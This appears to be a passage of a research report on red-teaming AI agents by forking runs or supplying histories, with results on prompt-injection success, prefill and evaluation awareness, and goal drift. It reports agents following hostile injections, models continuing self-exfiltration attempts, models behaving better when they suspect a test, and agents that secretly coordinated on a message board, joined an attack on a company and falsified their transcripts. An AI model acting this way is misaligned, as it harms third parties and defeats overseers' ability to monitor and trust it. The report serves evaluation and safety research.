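| 0.05 | 7 | 36 | 1.9 times | 129 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 52 | 1.3 times | 449 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 68 | 1.02 times | 1,091 |

Forking therefore saves much less than the number of turns suggests when the goal is to estimate a single attack's success rate. At r = 0.2, the best design uses about a quarter less compute than whole runs. Taking 100 forks from one prefix uses less compute in total than 100 whole runs, but more than six times as much per effective run.

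A tester comparing many wordings can keep most of the original saving by taking checkpoints from 20 separate runs and trying each of the 100 wordings once from every checkpoint. This takes about 43,000 units, compared with 139,000 for 2,000 whole runs, which is again a 3.2-fold saving. The estimate for each wording uses one fork from each of 20 different prefixes, so correlation between forks does not weaken it. Comparisons between wordings also become more precise, because every wording is tried on the same easy and difficult prefixes. The average over all the wordings is less certain than 2,000 results would suggest, because it depends on only 20 prefixes.

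### Forking to find an attack

A tester who only needs one working attack does not need representative prefixes. In the example with r = 0.2, ten whole runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one success and use 695 units. If the tester already has a checkpoint where the attack works 36% of the time, five forks from it have the same chance and use about 106 units. Keeping the prefix fixed also makes it easier to see whether a new wording helped.

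The tester risks choosing a prefix from which the attack never works. If they pick only one, at random, the chance of success stays below 56% however many forks they take. Three forks from each of six prefixes take slightly less work than the ten whole runs and give a 96% chance of success. It therefore makes sense to try several prefixes first, then concentrate on one where the agent comes close to obeying.

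Studies of reasoning models support this approach, though none tested attacks. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), forking was more likely to produce at least one correct answer than independent attempts using the same number of tokens. Evenly spaced forking points did better than random ones. *TreeAdv* (2026) divided 16 attempts per question among one, two or four starting runs. A model already trained to follow instructions learned best with one starting run, while a model without that training benefited from more variety at the start.

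Most of a search budget can go to attacks that never succeed. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran an automatic attacker on 50 RedTeamCUA cases, with up to ten full runs per case. In the cases where the attacker succeeded, it needed 1.2 to 3.2 runs on average, depending on the model. But against Claude Opus 4.8 it failed in 38 of the 50 cases, and those cases used at least 90% of the runs. Forking would save the most on such cases, if the failures were not caused by an unlucky choice of prefix.

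Testers still need whole runs to confirm what the search finds. In Wang and colleagues' searches, 71–76% of the attacks succeeded at least once. When they tested the finished attacks in whole runs on undefended agents, 44–50% succeeded. This drop doesn't measure how much starting partway through changed the agent's behaviour, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of tasks and each attack had up to 12 chances to succeed by luck during the search.

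## Whether the model notices that its history was supplied

A supplied history can match the machine's state in every detail and still contain wording or choices unlike the tested model's own. If the model reacts to that mismatch, an attack that starts at turn 31 measures how it continues someone else's work. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang et al.) distinguishes two such reactions. Detection means that the model, when asked, says someone else supplied earlier text. Resistance means that it departs from the supplied text and returns to its usual behaviour, whether or not it detects anything.

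### Detection and resistance on trivial preferences

A model that refuses to continue a supplied crime may be objecting to the crime, so its refusal doesn't show that it recognizes the text as someone else's. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They had GPT-5 write the questions, removed duplicates and kept 1,527, each in seven phrasings. For each model, they used only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They therefore knew the model's usual answer to each question and could check whether it returned to that answer.

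They supplied the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by a user message asking for a final choice. The supplied text argued either for the model's usual choice or against it. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, and scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of tampered cases the model disowns + share of untampered cases it accepts as its own)

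When tampered reasoning argued against its usual choice, Opus 4.5 distinguished it from its own reasoning with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It never labeled its own text as tampered, so it must have caught about 35% of the tampered cases. It returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of the tampered cases.

The two reactions often occurred separately. The table gives the share of cases in which Opus 4.5 showed only one of them.

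| Supplied text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete past turn | 4% | 28% |

When the tampering involved complete past turns, which matter most for long tasks, Opus 4.5 detected it in only 9% of cases but resisted it in about a third. A tester who only asked the model who wrote its history would miss most of the effect on its behaviour.

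Detection and resistance also have different causes. When another model reworded the supplied text but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose 4.7-fold, while resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against the model's usual choice rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. The model may therefore resist the text without detecting it, because it favours its usual answer whenever it gets another chance to choose.

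The detection figures depend on the experiment's setup, including how the model was questioned. Wang and colleagues could not write into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put the supplied reasoning in the visible answer, behind a tag. In 97% of the cases where the model detected this, it cited an unusual structure, chiefly the tag. For past turns, balanced accuracy stayed near 50% with the standard question but reached 69–72% when the model could reason first or read a description of how prefilling works.

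On 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to supplied reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it called its earlier answer a mistake or the question loaded, and almost never said that someone else had written the text. A model in a safety test can therefore reject nearly everything in a supplied history without detecting that it was supplied.

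### Agent transcripts

In a misalignment-continuation test, the tester gives a model a transcript in which an agent is already doing something seriously wrong, such as secretly copying an AI's weights, and checks whether the model continues the misconduct. Wang and colleagues used 500 transcripts that one model wrote and another checked for realism. They cut each transcript before one of its later harmful messages and had the tested model write a single continuation. GPT-5.2 continued the misconduct in about 6% of cases and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 42%.

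Newer models may do better because they are better aligned, or because they treat the misconduct as someone else's. Wang and colleagues therefore asked each model who had written the earlier turns, and Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts. Accuracy can't be calculated from that figure because the test had no controls that Opus 4.5 had written itself, as misconduct this serious is hard to elicit naturally. Its balanced accuracy would be 94% if it accepted all its own misconduct as its own, but 50% if it also denied writing 88% of that because such behaviour seemed out of character.

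In a test with harmless transcripts, six models repaired software, carried out simulated agent tasks and held ordinary chats, then tried to tell their own transcripts from one another's. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached 80.0% balanced accuracy on software repairs and 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 reached 41.0% on repairs and 74.0% on chats. Such large differences between types of task suggest that the models don't have a general ability to recognize their own work.

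Task success explains part of the variation, because some models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that ended with passing tests and claimed to remember the whole thinking process. A tester who compares a model's own successes with another agent's failures could therefore wrongly conclude that the model can recognize its own work.

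Hidden formatting accounts for another part. When Inspect, the testing software, reloaded GPT-5.2's turns from a log, it attached a tag containing a message identifier. The tag did not appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested model received it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as the reason for disowning a turn. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's results by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on software repairs, though the software repair shift could be chance because there were only 47 transcripts.

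In all these experiments, a question prompted the model to consider who had written its turns. Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either original or replaced. When asked how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. When the models were asked only to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a turn with a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but ignored the passage when it continued the conversation. A test log with no mention of tampering is therefore poor evidence that the model treated the history as its own.

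### A possible mechanism

A model could react to foreign text without being able to report it if the text changed how confidently it predicts the next word. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, propose that chat models track how surprising their recent input is and become less certain after surprising text. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the model's probability for each possible next word or word fragment w. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it gives two words equal chances.

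Five open models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model's entropy was measured as it read every answer. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B showed this difference only after chat training. The version trained only to predict text had nearly the same entropy on its own answers as on the other models'.

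To test whether surprise was responsible, G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed, added one word and measured the entropy of the next prediction, H′. The surprise of the added word is S = −log p(w). If the model's entropy was 0.5 and it had given the word a 5% chance, S is 3.0, well above what the model expected. Across many added words, the change followed roughly a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

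The slope a was similar in all the conditions tested, including the model without chat training. At the start of a chat answer, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when the word was exactly as surprising as expected. Outside the chat format, β was near zero. When the model writes its own text, its words are on average as surprising as expected (S equals H), so in a chat its uncertainty tends to fall as it writes. Text by someone else often contains words the model considered unlikely, and these raise its uncertainty again.

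G. and Lindsey then altered the model's internal activity. Pushing it towards the pattern associated with high surprise raised the entropy, and pushing it towards the pattern for low surprise lowered it. This is evidence that the internal estimate of surprise affects the output. They could not explain how it does so, or show that it accounts for the whole difference between the model's own text and foreign text.

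Explicit detection worked differently. When asked to think of a food and describe it, Llama 3.1 70B tends to settle on one before writing its first word. G. and Lindsey started its answer with "Haggis is", and the model correctly reported that someone had supplied the opening. They then replaced the intermediate results stored for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The model now reported that the opening was its own, even when they made the replacement after it had finished the answer. This replacement sharply reduced detection in all five subject areas where they tried it. They tried the reverse replacement in eight areas, and in all of them it made the model deny writing text that it had written. Changing only the part of the internal activity linked to surprise and entropy did not affect what the model reported.

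Because the mechanisms are separate, a model's claim that it wrote a history does not show that it will behave as it would after a history it did write. However, the experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the current frontier. An agent's context also alternates between its own turns and large amounts of text from other sources, such as command outputs and web pages. The experiments don't show how the effect would differ in that setting, or whether a difference of 0.1–0.4 in entropy changes how often an agent obeys a hostile comment.

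### Self-attribution bias

Some agents have to judge their own earlier actions, for example when a user asks them to check their code for security problems before it is deployed. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. They had ten models rate code and simulated computer use for risk or correctness on a scale from 0 to 10. In one test, the code contained a vulnerability because its author had followed a prompt injection. Models were up to five times as likely to approve such code when it appeared as their own work.

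The bias was strongest when the model had written the code itself. Its ratings were scored on how well they separated correct from incorrect patches, with 1.0 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning none. The score was 0.99 when a user presented the patch and 0.92 when the model rated its own patch from the previous turn. It was also 0.99 when the patch in the previous turn came from another model. Just telling the model that it had written a patch made little difference.

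Suppose the agent in the installation task ran an untrusted script at turn 12, and the tester wants to know whether it will report this when the user asks for a review. If another model wrote the history, the agent may criticize the decision to run the script more readily than if it had made that decision itself, and the test would make it look safer than it is. Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent tasks, and in one set of computer-use scenarios the bias toward leniency appeared even though the models had not chosen the actions. A tester therefore can't assume that a supplied history always removes the bias.

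### Errors in both directions

If d is the share of test cases in which the model recognizes the history as foreign, then

measured attack success = (1 − d) × success without recognition + d × success with recognition.

Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time when the model doesn't notice that its history was supplied, and the model always refuses when it does notice. If it notices 9% of the time, which is Opus 4.5's detection rate for preferences, the measured success rate is 18%, a small error. If it notices 88% of the time, which is Opus 4.5's detection rate for misaligned transcripts, the measured rate falls to 2.4%, which would make an attack test almost useless.

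Recognition can also raise the measured rate. Suppose the supplied history has the agent promise at turn 5 to leave the security settings alone. A model that treats that promise as someone else's may give it less weight, and so delete the directory more often than an agent that made the promise itself. In the example above, if the model always deleted the directory when it recognized the history, recognizing 9% of histories would raise the measured rate from 20% to 27%.

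A model that doesn't notice its history was supplied may still return to its usual behaviour, which can also make the measured attack success rate too low or too high. If the agent in the history ran strangers' commands unchecked, a normally careful model may start checking at turn 31, and the attack fails. If that agent checked everything and the tested model normally does not, the attack may succeed more often than it would against an agent that had worked that carefully by itself. A model that instead adopted bad habits from another agent's history would also distort the result.

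There is some evidence that models treat their own misconduct differently. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself elsewhere if it believed it had already begun the attempt. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to its own past instance. A model that abandons such an attempt because it recognizes that the history was supplied would pass the continuation test, but might still continue an attempt it had begun itself.

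### Recognizing a test

Prefill awareness concerns who wrote the earlier turns. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. An agent can suspect a test even if it wrote every turn itself, when the scenario looks contrived. It can also continue another model's turns without suspecting anything, as GPT-5.2 usually did in OpenAI's deployment simulation. The realism win rate used with Petri comes closer to measuring evaluation awareness than prefill awareness.

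Wang and colleagues' results extend to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports more recent figures, for models from late 2026. They come from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test. These signs appeared linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

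An artificial-looking history could make a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less if it leads the model to conclude that it is in a test. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment built to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

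Newer models' answers about who wrote their turns are also hard to interpret. In quick experiments, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models could identify their family but not their tier or version. If Opus 5.5 says it wrote turns that came from Opus 5, it may only have recognized them as Claude's.

It is also unclear how much such answers reflect a model's knowledge of its own past processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some models could use a memory of their earlier intentions to tell their own outputs from prefills, but such abilities were highly unreliable. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of related experiments, in which researchers plant a concept in a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. It concludes that other factors can explain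 much of the apparent introspection. Testers can still use the answers to find flaws in a history, such as a stray tag, whether or not the model can introspect.

### Remedies and their limits

When the tested model reaches the state by itself, the most effective remedy is to use the history it generated (an on-policy prefix), which removes both wording and choices that came from elsewhere. Even then, the model may deny that the turns are its own, as Opus 4.6 did for most of its successful software repairs.

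If the tester has to write the history, the tested model can help match its own style. Wang and colleagues had each model write the supplied text after reading five of its own ordinary answers. The rate at which Opus 4.5 detected supplied text fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer and from 9% to zero for past turns. Resistance fell by less, which is expected if it depends mainly on content. Having one model imitate another is less promising, because several models in the experiment with 198 conversations found imitated and paraphrased turns slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements.

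Formatting is easier to correct. The tester should compare the raw requests sent to the model in a whole run and in a partial run, since the transcript viewer may hide differences. Message identifiers, field order and tool format should all match. Matching them removes accidental clues but doesn't correct anything odd in the agent's decisions.

To measure what remains, the tester needs matched controls. In the installation task, these could be three groups of continuations, all with the same hostile comment at turn 30:

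1. The tested model's own 30 turns, unchanged.
2. The same commands and outputs, with the agent's messages reworded by another model.
3. Another agent's 30 turns, leading to the same state of the machine.

A difference in attack success between groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of wording, and a difference between groups 2 and 3 mainly shows the effect of the other agent's choices. On models that tie hidden reasoning to an unchanged history, groups 2 and 3 lose that reasoning. The tester should therefore remove it from group 1 too, and run a fourth group with the reasoning intact to measure the effect of removing it. Telling a 20% success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 independent continuations per group. Misalignment-continuation tests usually can't include group 1, because the model so rarely produces the misconduct itself. Testers can use harmless transcripts with the same tools and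 format to measure how often the model disowns its own turns in general, but not how often it would disown its own misconduct.

Testers should report detection and resistance separately, each alongside the rate for untampered histories. They should ask the model who wrote the earlier turns only after the attack has succeeded or failed, because asking sooner changes the result. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its text might not be its own, resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. With untampered histories, the share of answers they counted as resistance also rose, from 1% to 12%, so the warning made the model abandon some of its own positions too.

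## How behaviour differs when the agent builds the state itself

A supplied history can match the tested model's wording and format but still describe a situation the model would rarely reach. In a full run, the agent's early decisions affect which situations it meets later.

### States the agent seldom reaches

Statisticians call a mismatch between the cases in a test and those in real use distribution shift. Suppose the agent in the installation task reaches the hostile comment after a string of failed fixes in 10% of its runs and after steady progress in the rest. Suppose also that the attack succeeds 50% of the time after failed fixes and 5% of the time after steady progress, so its overall success rate is 9.5%. If half of the tester's histories contain a string of failed fixes, the measured rate is 27.5%. If they all show steady progress, it is 5%. A tester who knows how often each kind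 of history occurs in the agent's own runs can weight the results to match, but weighting can't correct for a kind of history that the test left out.

The classical analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the learner's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the result with a learner that cannot get back on track after its first error. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In a task of H steps, that error spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

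Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ × (H − t + 1), for t = 1 to H,

which is close to εH²/2 as long as errors are rare.

Suppose a tester starts an agent from each of the 40 turns in an expert's recording and finds that it errs 1% of the time. That suggests 0.4 wrong turns per task. If the agent works alone and never recovers from an error, it spends an average of 7.2 of the 40 turns off course, and 25 turns in a task twice as long. Agents often recover, so the off-course figures describe a worst case.

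Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitation learner's errors compound because a mistake may lead to observations unlike any in the expert's demonstrations. One remedy is to have the expert demonstrate what to do in states that the learner's own actions helped produce. A tester can do the equivalent by taking checkpoints from the tested agent's own runs.

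### RedTeamCUA's comparison of starting points

Liao and colleagues tested three agents on the same 50 high-risk tasks, once starting from the hostile page and once from the first step. One was Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, which asks the user to confirm critical actions and stops when it detects a possible injection. They also ran Operator "without checks", which simulates an inattentive user who approves everything.

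| Agent | Attack success when started at the page | Attack success in whole runs | Whole runs that reached the page | Attack success in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% | 46 of 50 | 11% |
| Operator without checks | 94% | 42% | 39 of 50 | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 35 of 50 | 71% |

Liao and colleagues attribute the drop largely to limited capability, such as failing to navigate to the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit this explanation well. The attack failed in 25 of its whole runs. In 15 of these, the agent never reached the page, and in another seven it tried to follow the hostile instruction but could not complete it.

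It fits Operator without checks less well. When runs started at the page, the attack succeeded 94% of the time. At that rate, it would have succeeded in about 37 of the 39 runs that reached the page, but it succeeded in only 21. In 16 of the other 18, the agent ignored the hostile instruction and continued with the user's task.

The way Liao and colleagues counted successes may explain much of this remaining gap. When agents started at the page, one success in three runs was enough, but for whole runs the paper lists a single outcome per task and does not mention repeats. The success rate per run can be estimated from the full benchmark, where attacks on Operator without checks succeeded at least once in 30.9% of cases, at least twice in 16.4% and all three times in 6.0%. These shares add up to the average number of successes in three runs, so dividing the total by three gives 17.8% per run,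 or 57% of the rate for at least one success. The same ratio would reduce the 94% to 54%, which matches the rate in whole runs that reached the page.

The same calculation gives 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 71% in whole runs that reached the page, and 18% for Operator, compared with 11%. These estimates are rough, and the true rates per run may be higher, because attacks on these high-risk tasks probably succeeded more consistently than attacks in the full benchmark. The 54% for Operator without checks is also uncertain, since it comes from only 39 runs and the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 68%.

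Task selection probably also widened the gap. If the 94% and 100% come from the same runs that Liao and colleagues used to pick the tasks, they partly reflect luck that fresh runs would not repeat. The step limits are unlikely to explain the gap, because agents had only ten steps when they started at the page and 50 in whole runs.

Navigation failures, counting and selection could therefore explain nearly all of the drop. The comparison provides little evidence that an agent treats the comment differently when it has found the page itself. To measure that effect, a tester would have to choose the tasks before seeing any results, run each one equally often from both starting points and report success per run.

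Navigation failures nearly disappeared in later agents. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach the page containing the injection in two of 46 whole runs, and the attack succeeded in 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the page in all 50 runs, but recognized the injection in 25 and fell for it in the other 25. For agents this capable, whole runs add little information about whether the agent can find the page. Liao and colleagues do not report results for these two agents when started on the page, so it is unclear whether those results would still differ from the whole-run results.

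The choice of tasks may matter as much as the starting point. Xiong and colleagues randomly drew 50 forum cases from the same benchmark. The benchmark's fixed injection succeeded in 16% of them against Opus 4.6, 4% against Claude Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task. That probably explains little of the difference from 50%, because in tests of their own adaptive attack, at least 87.5% of the runs that achieved the attacker's goal also completed the user's task. With ten attempts per case, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54% of cases against Opus 4.6, 24% against Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

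### Taking over a weaker agent's run

Some states are ones that a capable agent would almost never create but may not be able to leave. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund in which the system prompt tells the agent to maximize profit. Messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead, and no investment serves both aims. They measured how far the agent had drifted from its goal by where its money was:

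drift = ½ − ½ × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total money.

Drift is 0 when all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 when all of it serves the other.

In their own 30-step runs, all the models except GPT-4o-mini showed near-zero goal drift. The researchers then had the other models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

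The models drifted a good deal when they started from GPT-4o-mini's history, but a test on their own runs would have found almost no drift. The result from GPT-4o-mini's history is relevant if agents will take over from weaker ones in real use, for example in a service that switches models partway through a task, but it overstates the risk for a model that works alone.

The models inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments as well as its messages, so their drift was above zero before they made any decisions. In a related experiment, models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from the inherited environment state and an unclear instruction. A tester could check this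 by having the user order the new model to sell all holdings when it takes over, which would remove the investments but keep the history. In OpenAI's study of ordinary chats, errors from the environment outweighed those from the prefix.

Longer histories made recovery harder. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pursue low emissions as a temporary goal and keep doing so for ten steps after it should have returned to pursuing profit. Another model then took over. After a 16-step temporary phase, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps, but after a 32-step phase only GPT-5.1 did.

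A model's own earlier actions can also keep it pursuing an old goal. In the goal-reversal test, each model invested for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original system prompt to ask for low emissions and let it continue for ten more steps. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept investing for profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason. A model's own history can therefore still make test results misleading if the tester changes the instructions afterwards, because every earlier action then serves a goal that no longer appears in the prompt. The test doesn't show whether a model's own history influences it more than another model's would, because the researchers did not compare the two with the same content.

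The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while the pressure was to put the sickest first. Every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini in this setting. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

These results are the opposite of those in the previous section, where Claude Opus 4.5 often resisted supplied text and went back to its usual preferences. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will disregard a history it didn't produce, or that it will follow one.

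### Starting from recorded successes and failures

Checkpoints for late stages of a task have to come from runs that got that far, and those runs may contain better decisions than the agent usually makes. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good beginning helps. They recorded 15 attempts at each task in eight scientific fields, then started new attempts from parts of successful or failed recordings. They gave the agent either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, and replayed the tool calls so the environment matched the history.

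In routine workflows, such as training a model to predict material properties, giving an agent just one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate above that of agents given no steps. Steps from failed runs made little difference. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown molecule, early steps from a successful run did not help, and the success rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole solution.

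A tester who takes checkpoints only from successful runs can therefore overstate how often an agent would complete a dangerous task. The size of the error depends on the task and on where in the run the checkpoint was taken. In a routine task, even a checkpoint from the second step may inflate the completion rate. In a harder investigation, an early checkpoint may inflate it only slightly, while one taken just before the end mostly tests whether the agent can finish work it did not do itself. The experiment does not separate the benefit of inheriting that work from any effect the history had on the agent's reasoning.

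### Mistakes in the agent's own history

Tidy histories lack the errors that build up over a long run, and those errors can cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so errors from earlier turns did not count against it.

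Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in earlier turns rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after a long history but no better at handling errors in it. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but all three got worse as the researchers added errors. Asking models to write out their working did not remove the effect.

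Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Current frontier agents also reason, so a tester should not assume that they share this weakness. But keeping a running total is a simple case, because the model can work out each update afresh from the list. An agent that misread an error message at turn 12 may have based much of its later work on that misreading.

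Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% in the household benchmark ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action. These estimates depend on judgement, and an agent can also fail repeatedly because the task was difficult from the start.

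A single wrong value can persist too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B count records without reasoning first. Around step 100, Serval changed one count in the model's earlier output to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. With a reminder of the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

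A tester could accidentally remove a mistake in the same way. Suppose the agent in the installation task has wrongly believed since turn 12 that it backed up the security directory. If the tester adds an accurate summary at turn 30 to give the agent a clear starting point, the agent may learn that no backup exists and refuse to delete the directory. In its own run, the agent might have deleted the directory, expecting to be able to restore it.

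Added text can also cause mistakes. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every step, the model lost count in all 20 runs, whereas it lost count in none of the runs without that text. Notes that testing software adds to each turn could have a similar effect, at least on a small model.

### What partial runs leave out

Partial runs can leave out four things that affect the result of a whole run. Each omission can make the measured risk too high or too low.

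| Left out | Measured risk is too high if | Measured risk is too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Early refusal or detection | The agent would usually have stopped before the starting point | An early check would have reassured it, for example because the user told it to trust the forum |
| The agent's plans and notes | Its plan would have kept it on the user's task | A note from an earlier turn prepares a harmful action for later |
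| Accumulated mistakes | They would have prevented the attack from working | They would have made the agent readier to try a stranger's fix |
| Channels the tester did not foresee | The agent would have found a warning or asked someone for advice | It would have found tools, information or other agents to help it do harm |

Early refusal matters most when the task itself is harmful. Suppose an agent refuses such a task within ten turns in 70% of runs and completes it in half of the others, for an overall success rate of 15%. A test that starts at turn 20 with a cooperative history could measure 50%. If the checkpoints come from the agent's own runs, the tester can correct this figure by counting the runs that ended in refusal. The tester can't make this correction when someone else wrote the history, because there are no earlier runs to count.

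An agent usually can't detect an injection until it reads the hostile text. Opus 4.6's 25 detections in Liao and colleagues' whole runs came at that point, so a test that starts just before the hostile comment should be able to capture them. Such a test would miss an earlier warning sign, such as a suspicious post from the same user at turn 18.

A fork can preserve the agent's plans and notes if the tester restores its memory files and hidden reasoning, but a history the tester wrote contains only the plans the tester thought of. If the agent would have planned to check every command against official documentation, leaving out that plan makes the attack look more dangerous than it is. If the agent pursues a harmful aim over many turns, the test is more likely to understate the danger, because the tester may not know about the aim.

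An agent's mistakes can make it more willing to do harm but less able to do it. Failed fixes may make it more willing to follow the comment, but a broken installation or lost administrator rights may stop it from deleting anything. Tests that start from a clean state at each milestone remove both the obstacles the agent created and anything useful it found on the way, such as a password in a log file.

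A communication channel that the tester didn't foresee is the hardest omission to correct, because the tester doesn't know to add it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board on a service they shared. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards in training since May.

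A tester who restored one of these agents on an isolated machine would probably have underestimated what it could do, because a local snapshot would not have included the shared service or later messages from other agents. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents who started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by accident, and a tester is unlikely to write that situation into a history. Whole runs would also have missed the board if the agents had run one at a time or without the shared service.

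The incident also shows that a recording may not match what the agent did. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record so that they showed a different command from the one that ran. Replaying such a recording runs the command in the transcript, which may leave the machine in a state that the original agent never reached. The exact comparison in the unchanged-restore test can reveal the difference, provided the agent could not alter the saved snapshot.

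## From partial-run results to the risk of a whole run

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk over a whole task. If attacks succeed fairly often in whole runs, the tester can count the successes. A risk of one in a thousand is much harder to measure, because even 1,000 whole runs have a 37% chance of containing no successful attack. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate such risks from separate stages of a task.

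### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a dangerous task into milestones, such as downloading wallet software, creating a wallet and generating an address. The tester starts the agent several times at each milestone, from a state in which a person has already completed the earlier ones. In simplified form, the estimate is the product of the success rates:

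P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁),

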